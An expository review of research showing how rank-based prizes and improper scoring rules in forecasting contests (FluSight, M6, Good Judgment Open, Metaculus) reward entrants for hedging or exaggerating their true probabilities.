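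Contests that pay by rank can reward dishonest forecasts even when entrants have the same information. Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, assume that all the entrants share the same belief and know that they do. Suppose ten of them think an event has a 0.7 chance. In equilibrium, seven report 1 and three report 0, so each has a one-in-ten chance of winning (0.7/7 for those who report 1 and 0.3/3 for those who report 0). An entrant who switched to the honest 0.7 would never win, because someone else would always be exactly right.

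This pattern extends to several events if there are enough entrants. Frongillo and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium where entrants don't randomise, they report only zeros and ones once the number of entrants exceeds 1/p₀, where p₀ is the probability of the least likely combination of outcomes. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 combinations, so the result requires more than 1,024 entrants, and 20 events require more than a million. The result therefore applies to large public contests on a few questions. Frongillo and colleagues suspect that less extreme reports may sometimes be advantageous when there are fewer entrants.

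The winner of such a contest is lucky rather than well calibrated, and we can learn almost nothing about the probabilities from the winning forecast. But in the example, seven of the ten reports are 1 and the other three are 0, so the average report is 0.7, which is exactly what the forecasters all believe. Misreporting can therefore hurt someone who relies on the winner much more than someone who uses the whole crowd.

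*The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013) studies a prize for the single-number forecast closest to the outcome, where each entrant has some private information. According to Witkowski and colleagues, under the paper's assumptions the simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones. They counter that modern methods of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averages in practice and can take advantage of honest reports.

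### Why a strong forecaster hedges

When a contest covers several events, a well-informed forecaster's best strategy can be to report less confidence than they have. Each entrant's reports on m events form a point in an m-dimensional cube whose corners are the possible combinations of outcomes. The total Brier penalty is the squared distance from that point to the corner that comes true, so the entrant nearest that corner wins.

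A better-informed forecaster can still score worse than a rival most of the time. Suppose there are two independent events, and the likelier outcome of each has probability 0.6. One forecaster knows which outcomes are likelier and honestly gives each of them 0.6. A rival who knows nothing reports 0.5 for both events and receives a penalty of 0.50 whatever happens. The informed forecaster's penalty is 0.32 if both likelier outcomes happen and at least 0.52 otherwise. Both happen with probability 0.36, so the informed forecaster loses to the rival 64% of the time.

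Monroe and colleagues work out the equilibrium for this case. The informed forecaster reports 0.5 on both events 37.5% of the time. Otherwise they report certainty about one event, chosen at random, and 0.5 for the other. The uninformed forecaster reports 0.5 on both events 75% of the time, and otherwise reports 0.25 or 0.75 for each. The informed forecaster never reports 0.6 and wins about 56% of these contests.

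For more events, suppose the informed forecaster gives the likelier outcome of each event a probability of 1/2 + d, while the rival reports 1/2 throughout. Multiplying out the penalties shows that the informed forecaster wins if the share of likelier outcomes that come true exceeds 1/2 + d/2. If the true probability is 0.7, an honest report needs more than 60% of them to come true, but a report of 0.6 needs only 55%. The hedged report therefore wins whenever the honest one does, and in some other cases too:

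| Report for every likelier outcome | Expected Brier score per event | Standard deviation of the total over 20 events | Chance of winning, 20 events | Chance of winning, 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.21 | 0.82 | 83% | 98.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.23 | 69% | 86.1% |

Monroe and colleagues prove a more general version, in which forecasters need only be approximately truthful, meaning that the root-mean-square gap between their reports and beliefs is below a small number ε. In the proof, the informed forecaster hedges by reporting halfway between their belief and 1/2. If the likelier outcome occurs in many events, the hedged report beats every rival whose reports are near 1/2. If it occurs in fewer, the hedged report is closer to the outcomes than a nearly honest one would have been. In both cases the informed forecaster does at least as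 well by hedging, and for some outcomes strictly better. So there is no equilibrium in which everyone is approximately truthful, however many events the contest has.

In their example, the true probability is 0.9 and there are at least 32 events. They write that reporting 0.7 throughout is strictly better than any strategy within 0.04 of the truth. This doesn't follow from the theorem's conditions, which the 2025 conference version prints in full. The margin ε must be less than 1/2 − √(0.7 × 0.3) − 2/√m, so a margin of 0.04 would take about 1.3 million events, and any margin at all would take about 2,300. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and the table shows that hedging against an uninformed, honest rival can be worthwhile with only 20 events.

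### Variance as the common mechanism

In the table, reports of 0.6 and 0.8 have the same expected Brier score, but one raises the chance of winning and the other lowers it, because their scores differ in variance. A report near 1/2 gets a similar penalty whether or not the event happens, while a report near 0 or 1 gets either a very small penalty or a very large one.

Over many events, the difference between two entrants' total scores roughly follows a bell curve. If an entrant expects to lead by μ and the difference has standard deviation σ, their chance of winning is about Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A smaller σ therefore helps an entrant who expects to be ahead (μ > 0), and a larger σ helps one who expects to be behind (μ < 0). Either may accept a slightly worse expected score to change σ in their favor. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic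 Forecasters* (2021) describes the trailing entrant's version of this trade, in which forecasters accept a worse expected score to increase the variance of their scores.

Suppose two entrants have one question left, both believe the event has a 70% chance of happening, and one trails by 0.05 in total Brier score. If both report 0.7, they receive equal penalties and the trailing entrant is certain to lose. If the trailing entrant reports 0.9 instead and the event happens, their penalty is 0.01 and the leader's is 0.09. That 0.08 difference is enough to overtake the leader, so the trailing entrant's chance of winning rises from zero to 70%.

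The leader, by contrast, could guarantee victory by copying the other entrant's report, if they knew it. The leader wants to reduce the variance of the difference in scores, which means moving towards the rivals' reports. In the example from Monroe and colleagues, the rivals believe the probability is 1/2, so moving towards them means hedging. If the rivals were all reporting 0.95, a leader who believed 0.7 might have to report a more extreme probability to protect the lead.

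### Is honesty best in the long run?

Many people have assumed that these incentives fade as contests get longer. Monroe and colleagues quote Aldous, who wrote in a 2019 article that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest.'" The reasoning is that luck averages out over many independent events, so the best forecaster finishes ahead whether or not they play strategically.

In the table, honesty lowers the informed forecaster's chance of winning by about nine percentage points with 20 events but by less than two with 100, and the loss keeps shrinking as events are added. Monroe and colleagues prove that reports need not converge to beliefs, but their theorem doesn't show that honesty remains a large disadvantage. They acknowledge that their definition of approximate truthfulness is stricter than the usual one, which requires only that honesty come close to the best achievable reward. With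 a fixed number of rivals, honesty in their example would satisfy the usual definition with enough events. An entrant who uses software to search for the submission most likely to win might still hedge, because the search would favor a hedged submission even if it improved the chance of winning only slightly.

The same paper also proves a positive result for contests between two entrants. When an entrant's reports on all events but one are fixed, their chance of winning is an S-shaped curve in the number of points they gain on their rival from the remaining event. Near the middle, the curve is almost straight. On a straight line, each extra point adds the same amount to the chance of winning, whichever way the event turns out, so maximising the chance of winning is the same as maximising the expected score. A proper score then rewards honest reports, as intended.

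How honest the entrant will be depends on how straight the curve is. Suppose the curve stays within ε of a line with slope β over the relevant range. A misreport of size g then lowers the chance of winning by βg² through its effect on expected score, and the curve's departure from the line can raise that chance by at most 2ε. No misreport larger than √(2ε/β) can therefore improve the entrant's chance of winning. For two evenly matched entrants whose difference in scores on the other events is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, β is about 0.04 and ε about 0.00007, so neither would move any report by more than about 0.06.

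The full theorem assumes that each entrant is uncertain about the difference in total scores, with a standard deviation above 4, and thinks their chance of winning is between roughly 0.2 and 0.8. The largest worthwhile misreport then shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of events, so sixteen times as many events would halve it if the entrants stayed evenly matched.

These conditions are hard to meet together. If two forecasters differ by 0.1 on events with probabilities near 0.7, the standard deviation of the gap in their total scores reaches 4 after about 1,900 events. If they differ by 0.3, it takes about 210. Uncertainty about the rival's reports can reduce these numbers. But the proof also requires the expected gap to be no larger than the standard deviation, which over 1,900 events means an average difference of at most about 0.002 in Brier score per event.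 A lasting difference in skill would easily exceed that. Two contestants might still be nearly honest outside these conditions, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

### Which real contests fit

The hedging theorem applies only when a clear leader knows roughly what its rivals believe. A forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, partly met these conditions. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the tournament scored entrants by cumulative Brier score on more than 200 questions and that the Good Judgment Project won. A team that knew it was well ahead would have had a reason to move its forecasts towards its rivals'. But Monroe and colleagues think such a dominant entrant is rare.

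They expect the theorem about near-honesty to apply to geopolitical contests with a moderate number of questions, and to data-science contests whose leaderboards are noisy enough to keep entrants unsure of their position. But they prove it only for two contestants, and most contests have more. In a group of ten equally skilled forecasters with independent scores, each has to beat the best of the other nine, whose score will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations better than average. Each forecaster can therefore expect to do worse than the score they need to beat, even though they are evenly matched with every individual rival, so taking more risk can help any of them.

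This is probably the usual situation in large contests, so theory predicts extremising more often than hedging, even among skilled entrants. The same prediction should hold when several entrants win prizes, if the cut-off is high. The Good Judgment Project, for example, gave "superforecaster" status to the top 2% of its forecasters, and most good forecasters would expect to miss that cut-off. Witkowski and colleagues report that the winner of Kaggle's 2017 college basketball contest modelled both the games and competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

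Misreporting may matter less to an organiser who only wants to identify the best forecaster than to one who wants to use the probabilities. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that, with enough events, the usual contest has an equilibrium in which the best forecaster wins with high probability despite substantial misreporting. The number of events needed would grow only with the logarithm of the number of entrants. But they haven't proved this, and they note that it doesn't account for the time entrants spend on strategy instead of improving their forecasts.

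## Real forecasts re-scored and contests simulated

The proofs show that forecasters can gain by misreporting, but most of them use invented beliefs and simplified rivals. To estimate how much forecasters could gain in practice, researchers have altered real teams' forecasts to suit the score or simulated contests thousands of times. These studies can measure the incentive to misreport but not whether anyone acted on it, because contests record what entrants submitted and not what they believed.

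### Influenza forecasts with credit for near misses

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run an influenza forecasting contest called FluSight since the 2013/14 season. Before the pandemic, teams submitted weekly forecasts of the percentage of outpatient visits that would be for influenza-like illness in each of the next four weeks, along with the season's starting week, peak week, and peak percentage. They spread their probability over ordered bins, one week wide for the timing questions and 0.1 percentage points wide for the others.

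The organisers wanted to give credit for near misses. McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, give the example of a season that peaks in week 10. A team's score is then the logarithm of the total probability it gave to weeks 9, 10 and 11. In general, if r(t) is the probability reported for bin t and the outcome falls in bin y, the "multibin" log score is

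log[r(y − d) + … + r(y) + … + r(y + d)],

where d is the number of bins on each side that also count. By the 2016/17 season, d was 1 for the timing questions and 5 for the levels of illness. Higher is better, and the best possible score is 0.

Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, shows that this equals the ordinary log score of a blurred forecast, apart from a constant. Take d = 1, and blur the report by replacing each week's probability with the average of that week and its two neighbours:

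b(t) = [r(t − 1) + r(t) + r(t + 1)]/3.

The sum inside the multibin score is 3b(y), so the score is log b(y) + log 3. (For other values of d, the constant is log(2d + 1). The formula also requires empty outermost bins, which the organiser can ensure by adding spare bins at the ends.) The team can't affect the constant, so it wants the best log score for its blurred report. Since the log score is strictly proper, the blurred report should ideally match the team's belief. The team should therefore submit a forecast sharper than its belief, because the blurring will spread it out.

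Suppose a team believes that the peak will come in week 3, 4 or 5, with probability one third each. If it reports this honestly, it scores log 1 = 0 when the peak comes in week 4, but only log(2/3) when it comes in week 3 or 5, because the team gave no probability to one of the three weeks that count. Its expected score is −0.270. If the team instead claims to be certain of week 4, it scores 0 in all three cases. The false report never scores lower than the honest one and scores higher two times out of three.

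Bracher works out the best report for three other beliefs as well:

| Belief about the peak week | Best report | Expected score, honest report | Expected score, best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 each on weeks 3, 4 and 5 | Week 4 for certain | −0.270 | 0 |
| 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4, 1/12 on weeks 2 to 6 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 on weeks 3 to 5 | −0.447 | −0.375 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 on weeks 2 to 6 | 1/2 each on weeks 3 and 5 | −0.637 | −0.462 |
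| 0.6, 0.2, 0.125, 0.05, 0.025 on weeks 2 to 6 | About 0.91 on week 3 and 0.09 on week 5 | −0.417 | −0.256 |

The best reports in the last two rows do more than overstate the team's confidence. In the third row, the best report gives no probability to week 4, which the team thinks is most likely. In the fourth, it gives none to week 2, which the team thinks has a 60% chance. Anyone who took these reports at face value would be wrong about which week to prepare for, as well as how sure to be.

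### Re-scoring the Los Alamos forecasts

Bracher then tried this on real forecasts. He took the national forecasts that a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the strongest entrants over several years, had submitted in 2016/17. Treating each one as the team's belief, he calculated the report with the best expected multibin score. He didn't use the outcomes to do this, so the team could have made the same changes before submitting. Finally, he scored both versions against what happened:

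| Forecast | Original score | Score after optimising |
|---|---|---|
| Illness 1 week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Illness 2 weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 |
| Illness 3 weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 |
| Illness 4 weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 |
| Week the season starts | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| Peak week | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| Height of the peak | −0.62 | −0.59 |

The scores improved on all seven targets. With the logarithm undone, the typical probability (the geometric mean) given to values near the outcome rose from about 74% to 83% for forecasts one week ahead. For the height of the peak, where the gain was smallest, it rose from about 54% to 55%.

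This result covers one team in one season, and Bracher compares scores, not finishing places, so we don't know whether the changes would have improved the team's ranking. Some of the gain may also be unrelated to the flaw in the score, because sharpening helps any forecast that was too spread out. But the optimised forecasts for illness one week ahead also had separate spikes with gaps of zero probability between them, and the ordinary log score would give a forecast like that minus infinity if the outcome fell in a gap. Bracher thinks public health experts would be unlikely to find such forecasts useful.

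Nicholas Reich and colleagues, who had used the score in a large comparison of FluSight models, already knew that it was improper. Bracher reports that they had defended it as measuring "accuracy of practical significance", and their reply to him discussed how useful different scores are in public health. Their case has some force, because a hospital planner may not care whether the peak comes in week 9 or week 10, and health agencies often revise illness figures afterwards, which can move an outcome into the next bin.

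That is a good reason to publish the multibin score, but a weaker reason to rank teams by it. Once teams optimise for the score, the planner gets the spiky forecasts and misplaced peaks, which are harder to use than honest ones. Bracher recommends judging forecasts by a proper score, such as the ordinary log score, and also reporting measures that are easier to interpret. Organisers could also tolerate small errors by using wider fixed bins. The log score stays proper whatever bins they choose, but a near miss across a bin boundary would still count as a miss.

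Bracher strongly doubts that any team gamed the score knowingly, but he thinks teams could have done so without realizing it. Forecasters commonly choose a model's settings by checking which would have scored best on past seasons. If they use the multibin score for this, they will tend to pick settings that make the forecasts too sharp. At least one competing team mostly avoided this problem. Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018), in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, used the ordinary log score to weight the models in their ensemble and for most of their internal evaluation, partly because it is proper.

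### How FluSight has scored forecasts since

Starting with the 2019/20 season, FluSight stopped giving credit for probability placed on neighbouring bins. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's letter and the reply. A forecast's score became the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct bin alone. According to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, the organisers also replaced any score below −10 with −10, so that one very bad forecast couldn't ruin a team's average.

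That limit makes the log score improper too, as Bracher, Reich and two colleagues later pointed out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. A team loses little by reporting zero for a very unlikely outcome, and it can move that probability to other outcomes. But this raises its expected score only if it considers the outcome less likely than about 1 in 8,000. With the 131 bins that FluSight used for levels of illness, reporting zeros can't raise the expected score by more than about 0.006, whereas the multibin score let the Los Alamos forecasts gain between 0.03 and 0.11.

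When the contest resumed after the pandemic, the organisers changed what teams forecast and how they were scored. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* describes forecasts of weekly hospital admissions, which the organisers grade by the weighted interval score. Teams now submit quantiles, such as the number that they think admissions have a 90% chance of staying at or below. The score penalises wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them, in proportions that give teams their best expected score when they report honest quantiles. Thirty teams took part in 2024/25, according to *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*.

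The CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* lists models in order of their relative score, which compares each model's average with that of a simple baseline. Even this score isn't perfectly proper. MacKay (2025) observes in *Who has the best probabilities?* that a proper score can become improper when the organiser divides it by a comparator's score on the same events. The division gives less weight to outcomes on which the baseline does badly, much like the outcome weights that Brehmer and Gneiting studied. The effect should be small when the averages cover many places and weeks, because no single outcome changes the baseline's average much. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten seasons of the contest by CDC researchers, also used a relative interval score for the recent seasons and a log score for the earlier ones.

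None of these changes affects a team that cares only about its rank. A finance contest provides the best measurement of how much such a team can gain from strategy.

### Playing for rank in the M6 investment challenge

M6 was a year-long competition on 100 assets, half of them large US stocks and half exchange-traded funds. It had a separate challenge for probability forecasts, but Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, studies the part in which teams chose portfolios. Teams reported no probabilities in this part, so they could not misreport a belief in the sense used so far. The equivalent of misreporting is to choose a portfolio other than the one with the best expected score in order to finish higher.

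Teams submitted a new portfolio every four weeks, 12 times in all. They could bet on prices rising (a long position) or falling (a short position). The score was the total return divided by the day-to-day variability of returns, essentially a Sharpe ratio. The top five teams over the year won prizes, as did the top three in each quarter.

To find out whether the final ranking reflected skill at all, Staněk first tested whether the results of the 163 teams that took part all year were compatible with every team having the same expected Sharpe ratio. With so many teams and so little data, the standard test found a difference in every simulated contest between equally good teams. After Staněk recalibrated it by resampling, its false alarm rate in simulations was 5.5%, against a target of 5%. Applied to the real portfolios, the recalibrated test gave a p-value of 0.926, which means that if all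 the teams had been equally good, differences at least this large would have arisen about 93% of the time.

The teams may still have differed in skill, since one year may be too short to tell. In Staněk's simulations, a team that could consistently earn almost double the market's risk-adjusted return reached the top ten only 14.6% of the time. If skill helps so little, entrants have more reason to look for other ways to improve their rank.

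To see what strategy could achieve, Staněk simulated an entrant that could not predict prices. It picks assets at random and controls only the proportion of short positions. He found its best policy by dynamic programming, starting with the last four-week period. For each possible gap between the entrant and its strongest rival, the computer finds the proportion of short positions that gives the best chance of finishing first. It then uses those chances to find the best proportions for the period before, and so on back to the start.

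The M6 score divides returns by their variability, so taking bigger risks doesn't help by itself. An entrant can instead separate itself from the field by taking short positions, because about three quarters of the positions in a typical M6 portfolio were long. A mostly short portfolio rises and falls at different times from the others, so the best policy starts with one. If the entrant is then level or ahead, it switches to mostly long positions so that it gains when its pursuers do. If it is far behind or time is running out, it goes short again. Forecasters likewise seek variance when they trail and avoid it when they lead.

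Staněk entered this strategy and several others in simulated contests against 162 teams that chose at random, with a typical mix of long and short positions:

| Entrant | Expected score | Chance of first place | Chance of a top-20 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, like the other teams | 2.96 | 0.6% | 12.3% |
| Equal long positions in every asset | 6.37 | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Some ability to predict returns | 11.76 | 1.5% | 26.9% |
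| Strategy aimed at first place | −6.78 | 1.9% | 12.6% |

Playing for rank tripled an entrant's chance of winning, even though the strategy's expected score was negative. This was a slightly larger improvement than entrants got from being able to earn almost double the market's risk-adjusted return. The strategy also led to a disproportionate number of finishes at the very bottom. An entrant who held a little of everything had more than twice the expected score of a random portfolio, but about a sixth of its chance of winning.

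The temptation was much weaker when the prize was easier to win. When Staněk optimised the strategy for a top-20 place instead, it succeeded 14.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for a random portfolio.

Staněk also ran a version that resampled the prices and portfolios from M6 itself, in which the strategy aimed at first place won 5.9% of the time, almost ten times the rate for a typical entrant. But this version reuses only 12 four-week periods, and he suggests that the higher success rate comes from the market's below-average returns that year, which would have favoured short positions. The 1.9% figure is probably a better guide to an ordinary year. Although that is a low success rate, the strategy has no downside for an entrant who cares only about winning.

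### What the M6 teams did

Consistent with this, teams that submitted portfolios with many short positions were over-represented at both the top and the bottom of the rankings. Teams with more long positions than the median took only one of the 25 top-five places across the four quarters and the full year. Teams with fewer long positions were about ten times as likely to finish in the top ten according to the preprint, and more than eight times as likely to get a top rank according to the journal version (Staněk, 2025).

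Falling prices, which favor short positions, may explain part of the gap, since a portfolio of equal long positions lost money in every quarter but the last. Staněk replies that the pattern also appears in the last quarter, when that portfolio did well. However, the pattern was weaker then. That quarter, 7.1% of the teams with more short positions finished in the top ten, compared with 1.8% of the others.

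We also can't infer anyone's motive from the pattern, because a team that sincerely expected prices to fall would have submitted the same portfolio as one trying to stand out. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, found that participants took much more risk in their portfolios than their own forecasts justified. We would expect this from people playing for a prize, but overconfidence or a poor method for turning forecasts into investments could produce the same result.

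Staněk quotes entrants' own accounts, which are the best evidence of intent. Miguel Perez Michaus, who came second in the combined forecasting and investment ranking, described adjusting risk "to maximize my chances for the duathlon prize", partly on the basis of projections of the leaderboard. Another entrant, who won a quarter of the separate forecasting challenge, submitted an uninformative baseline probability forecast in the last month to limit the damage to a good average. The entrant appears to have chosen that forecast to protect a position. Two accounts from successful entrants don't show how common this was. People may take such risks even without prize money, since Staněk cites experiments in which they did so to improve their rank when no prize was at stake.

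### How often a worse forecaster wins by luck

The temptation to forecast dishonestly depends partly on how reliably a contest rewards skill. If the best forecaster nearly always wins, they have little to gain from dishonesty. MacKay calculates how long a contest must be for the best forecaster to win that reliably.

Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.5. A perfect forecaster always reports 0.5 and receives a Brier penalty of 0.25 each time. A rival who is always off by 10 percentage points reports 0.4 or 0.6, and receives a penalty of 0.16 when the error is toward the actual outcome and 0.36 when it is away from it. The rival's penalty averages 0.26, so the perfect forecaster's average advantage is only 0.01 per question. Because of luck, the rival's penalty on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1, which is ten times that advantage.

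Over 100 questions, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.01, which equals the perfect forecaster's advantage, so the rival wins about 16% of the time. Over 400 questions, more than most contests have, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the rival wins about 2% of the time.

Contests usually have more than two entrants. With 100 questions and five rivals of this kind whose errors are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a contest with 300 entrants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Each entrant's reports missed the true probabilities by a fixed amount, up or down at random. This amount was spaced evenly across entrants, from 0 for the best to 0.3 for the worst.

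In one-on-one comparisons, an entrant with errors of 0.1 beat one with errors of 0.2 in 92% of simulations. But the winner of the whole contest was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate of the 300 entrants, and the most accurate entrants never won.

This happens because the best forecasters all submit nearly the same reports, so they get nearly the same score, as if there were only one of them. The entrants with errors of about 0.1 score slightly worse on average, but their reports differ, and in such a large group a few will, by chance, err towards what happened on most questions. So an entrant who knew every true probability could improve their chance of winning this contest by adding random errors to their own reports. Aldous's remark about honesty in the long run comes from this same article, whose simulations suggest that 100 questions are too few to count as a long run.

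The paradox depends on some entrants being almost perfect. When Aldous gave the best entrant an error of 0.15 and the worst 0.45, better forecasters won more often, although less reliably than one might expect. He also notes that real forecasters read the same evidence and so tend to make the same mistakes, whereas his simulated entrants err independently. Shared mistakes make forecasts more alike, which leaves fewer chances for one entrant to be very lucky. His results therefore probably overstate the role of luck in real contests, but they undermine the assumption that the winner of a large contest must be one of its best forecasters.

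MacKay applied similar reasoning to a contest he had won, a tournament in the mathematics department at York on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. His rule of thumb is that a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster if their average score beats the runner-up's by more than 0.02. He won by 0.002 and concludes that he probably got lucky.

He had also misreported. With a few matches left and a narrow lead over his head of department, he tried to protect the lead by submitting much more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. He then noticed that they were almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the head of department turned out to have been submitting throughout. Without knowing it, he had moved towards his rival's forecasts, as the theory recommends for a forecaster who is ahead.

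MacKay proposes collecting every forecast before the tournament starts. This would stop entrants from reacting to the standings, but it wouldn't make honesty optimal, because entrants can hedge in the way Monroe and colleagues describe without seeing a leaderboard. After 2014 the York tournament switched from the Brier score to the log score. Some players still put 100% on one outcome in the last matches and finished with a score of minus infinity.

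## What live forecasting contests show, with human and AI entrants

The winner of Kaggle's 2017 college basketball contest chose an entry for its chance of a top-five finish, and an entry chosen that way may well contain extreme probabilities. Suppose a contest averages the log score over 63 games, and an entrant who gives a favourite a 70% chance reports 99% instead. If the favourite wins, the entrant's average improves by ln(0.99/0.70)/63, or about 0.006. If it loses, the average falls by about 0.054. The exaggeration lowers the entrant's expected score, but in a tight field a gain of 0.006 can be worth many places, and an entrant who finishes 50th wins no more than one who finishes last. Entrants whose gambles fail also fall down the leaderboard, so the forecasts at the top will tend to be more extreme than those of the field as a whole.

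### A rule that rewarded early alarm

Forecasting websites can have these problems even when they run for years and cover thousands of questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined three of them: Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and Metaculus. They proved that the scoring rule on the first two was improper, even though it was built on the Brier score.

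Forecasters on these sites can update their reports daily, and the rule averaged their Brier scores over the days a question was open. This caused a problem with questions that could close early. A question about whether a leader will leave office within a year, for example, closes as soon as the leader leaves, so the average covers only the days up to then. Each early day therefore counted for much more if the event happened than if it didn't.

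In Sempere and Lawsen's example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks. Otherwise the question stays open for the full 52 weeks and resolves as "no". A forecaster reports r for the first two weeks and then, if nothing has happened, 0. Their expected penalty is

0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r².

The expected penalty is lowest at r = 0.74, where it is 0.026, compared with 0.081 for a forecaster who honestly reports 0.10. If the belief is p and the early period makes up a share w of the full one, the best early report is p/(p + (1 − p)w), which approaches 1 as w shrinks. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that a forecaster who believes 1% could do best by reporting 99.86%, if the event can happen only on the first day of a two-year question. That figure contains a slip, and the formula gives about 88%, which is still far above the forecaster's belief.

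As evidence that this affected real forecasts, they point to a Good Judgment Open question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The crowd's probability started out too high and then fell, much as the rule would encourage. They don't think anyone did this deliberately, because forecasters who treat their scores as feedback can drift towards whatever the rule rewards without intending to. But one question is weak evidence, and the crowd may just have overestimated the chance that he would leave.

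Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised it during the IARPA tournament, but the other participants voted not to fix it. Sempere and Lawsen suggest that the rule may explain some of the benefit the Good Judgment Project found in pushing its crowd forecasts towards 0 or 1, though they guess the effect was small. The rule is unlikely to explain the project's victory, because its superforecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than the other research teams, and Sempere and Lawsen's examples suggest an unfair advantage of 10% to 20%.

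The fix is to keep counting the days after an early close, with a score of zero for each. The first two weeks then have the same weight whether or not the event happens, and the best report in the example goes back to 0.10. Metaculus already scored this way, which caused some confusion because users who correctly predict an early event get a surprisingly small score.

No averaging rule can fix forecasters' impatience for points, however. One CSET-Foretell question asked whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. A forecaster in the platform's top 1% wrote that a "yes" would bring a lot of points soon, while a "no" would take years, and by then the points would no longer matter to them.

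### Prizes for the top few places

Metaculus used proper scores in its 2020–21 tournament on AI progress, and its instructions correctly told entrants to expect the highest score from reporting their true beliefs. But the prize money depended on rank. Metaculus paid the top five forecasters in each of three rounds and the top five overall. First place overall was worth $7,500, fifth place $1,500 and sixth place nothing.

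Sempere and Lawsen simulated how much an entrant could gain by distorting forecasts. They gave one forecaster perfect knowledge of the distribution behind each answer and entered them in a five-question contest against 30 less accurate rivals. Forecasting honestly, they reached the top three 13.5% of the time, not much better than the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting the spread of two forecasts raised it to 17.3%. With ten or more questions, distorting a single forecast gained much less.

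Sempere and Lawsen also simulated a contest with ten yes-or-no questions and 35 entrants. The most successful group were skilled forecasters who picked the question they thought was closest to 50% and changed their forecast on it to 0% or 100% at random. Equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly came last of the four groups, behind even the unskilled forecasters, some of whom got lucky. Their last place depends partly on the mix of entrants Sempere and Lawsen chose, but it fits the theory for contests with many entrants.

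Rank prizes also discourage forecasters from explaining their reasoning in comments, because rivals can use it to catch up. A top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money, after realising that sharing put them at a disadvantage. Eight of the site's ten leading forecasters commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered, although one commented on 60%. We don't know how often they would have commented without the incentive, and writing comments takes time. But the organisers of the AI tournament evidently saw a problem, because they required three comments for some of the later prizes.

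### How Metaculus divides prizes now

Metaculus has since changed how it ranks entrants and how it splits the money. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the current system, which starts from the "peer score". If r is the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, their peer score on that question is

100 × (ln r − the average of ln r across all rivals).

A forecaster who gave 0.8 to the outcome when every rival gave 0.6 gets a peer score of 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29 points. Peer scores on each question add up to zero across all entrants. A forecaster can't control what rivals report, so the forecast that maximizes their expected log score also maximizes their expected peer score, which makes the peer score proper.

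An entrant's total is the sum of their peer scores, with zero for any question they skip. Unlike an average, a sum rewards people for copying. The crowd's combined forecast usually beats most of the individuals in it, so someone who knows nothing can collect points by submitting that forecast on every question. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for the first part of many tournament questions to prevent this.

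Since March 2024, each entrant's share of the prize money has been proportional to the square of their total, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Sylvain's Metaculus post *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example in which the three entrants with positive totals have 1,200, 600 and 300 points and receive 76%, 19% and 5% of the pool. Shares proportional to the totals themselves would be 57%, 29% and 14%.

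Paying forecasters the square of their total score rewards variance. Suppose one forecaster is certain to finish with 20 points, and another will finish with either 0 or 40 on a coin toss. At a dollar a point, both expect $20. If the prize in dollars is the square of the total, the first gets $400 and the second expects $800, the average of $0 and $1,600. In general, the expected square of a total is the square of its expected value plus its variance. Any prize that grows faster than the score also rewards variance, because a lucky entrant gains more than an unlucky one loses.

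To see how much this affects reports, take a forecaster who has one question left, believes the event has a 70% chance, and faces a large number of rivals who have all reported 50%. Hold the rivals' other scores fixed, and ignore the forecaster's own effect on the size of everyone else's share. The report with the best expected prize is then:

| Prize proportional to | 1,200 points so far | 300 points so far | 0 points so far |
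|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.999 |
| Square of total score | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.999 |

If the prize depends on rank, a forecaster's best report depends on the gap to the next entrant. A forecaster who trails one of these rivals by 50 points has to report at least 0.83 to overtake them if the event happens. Metaculus accepts no report above 0.999.

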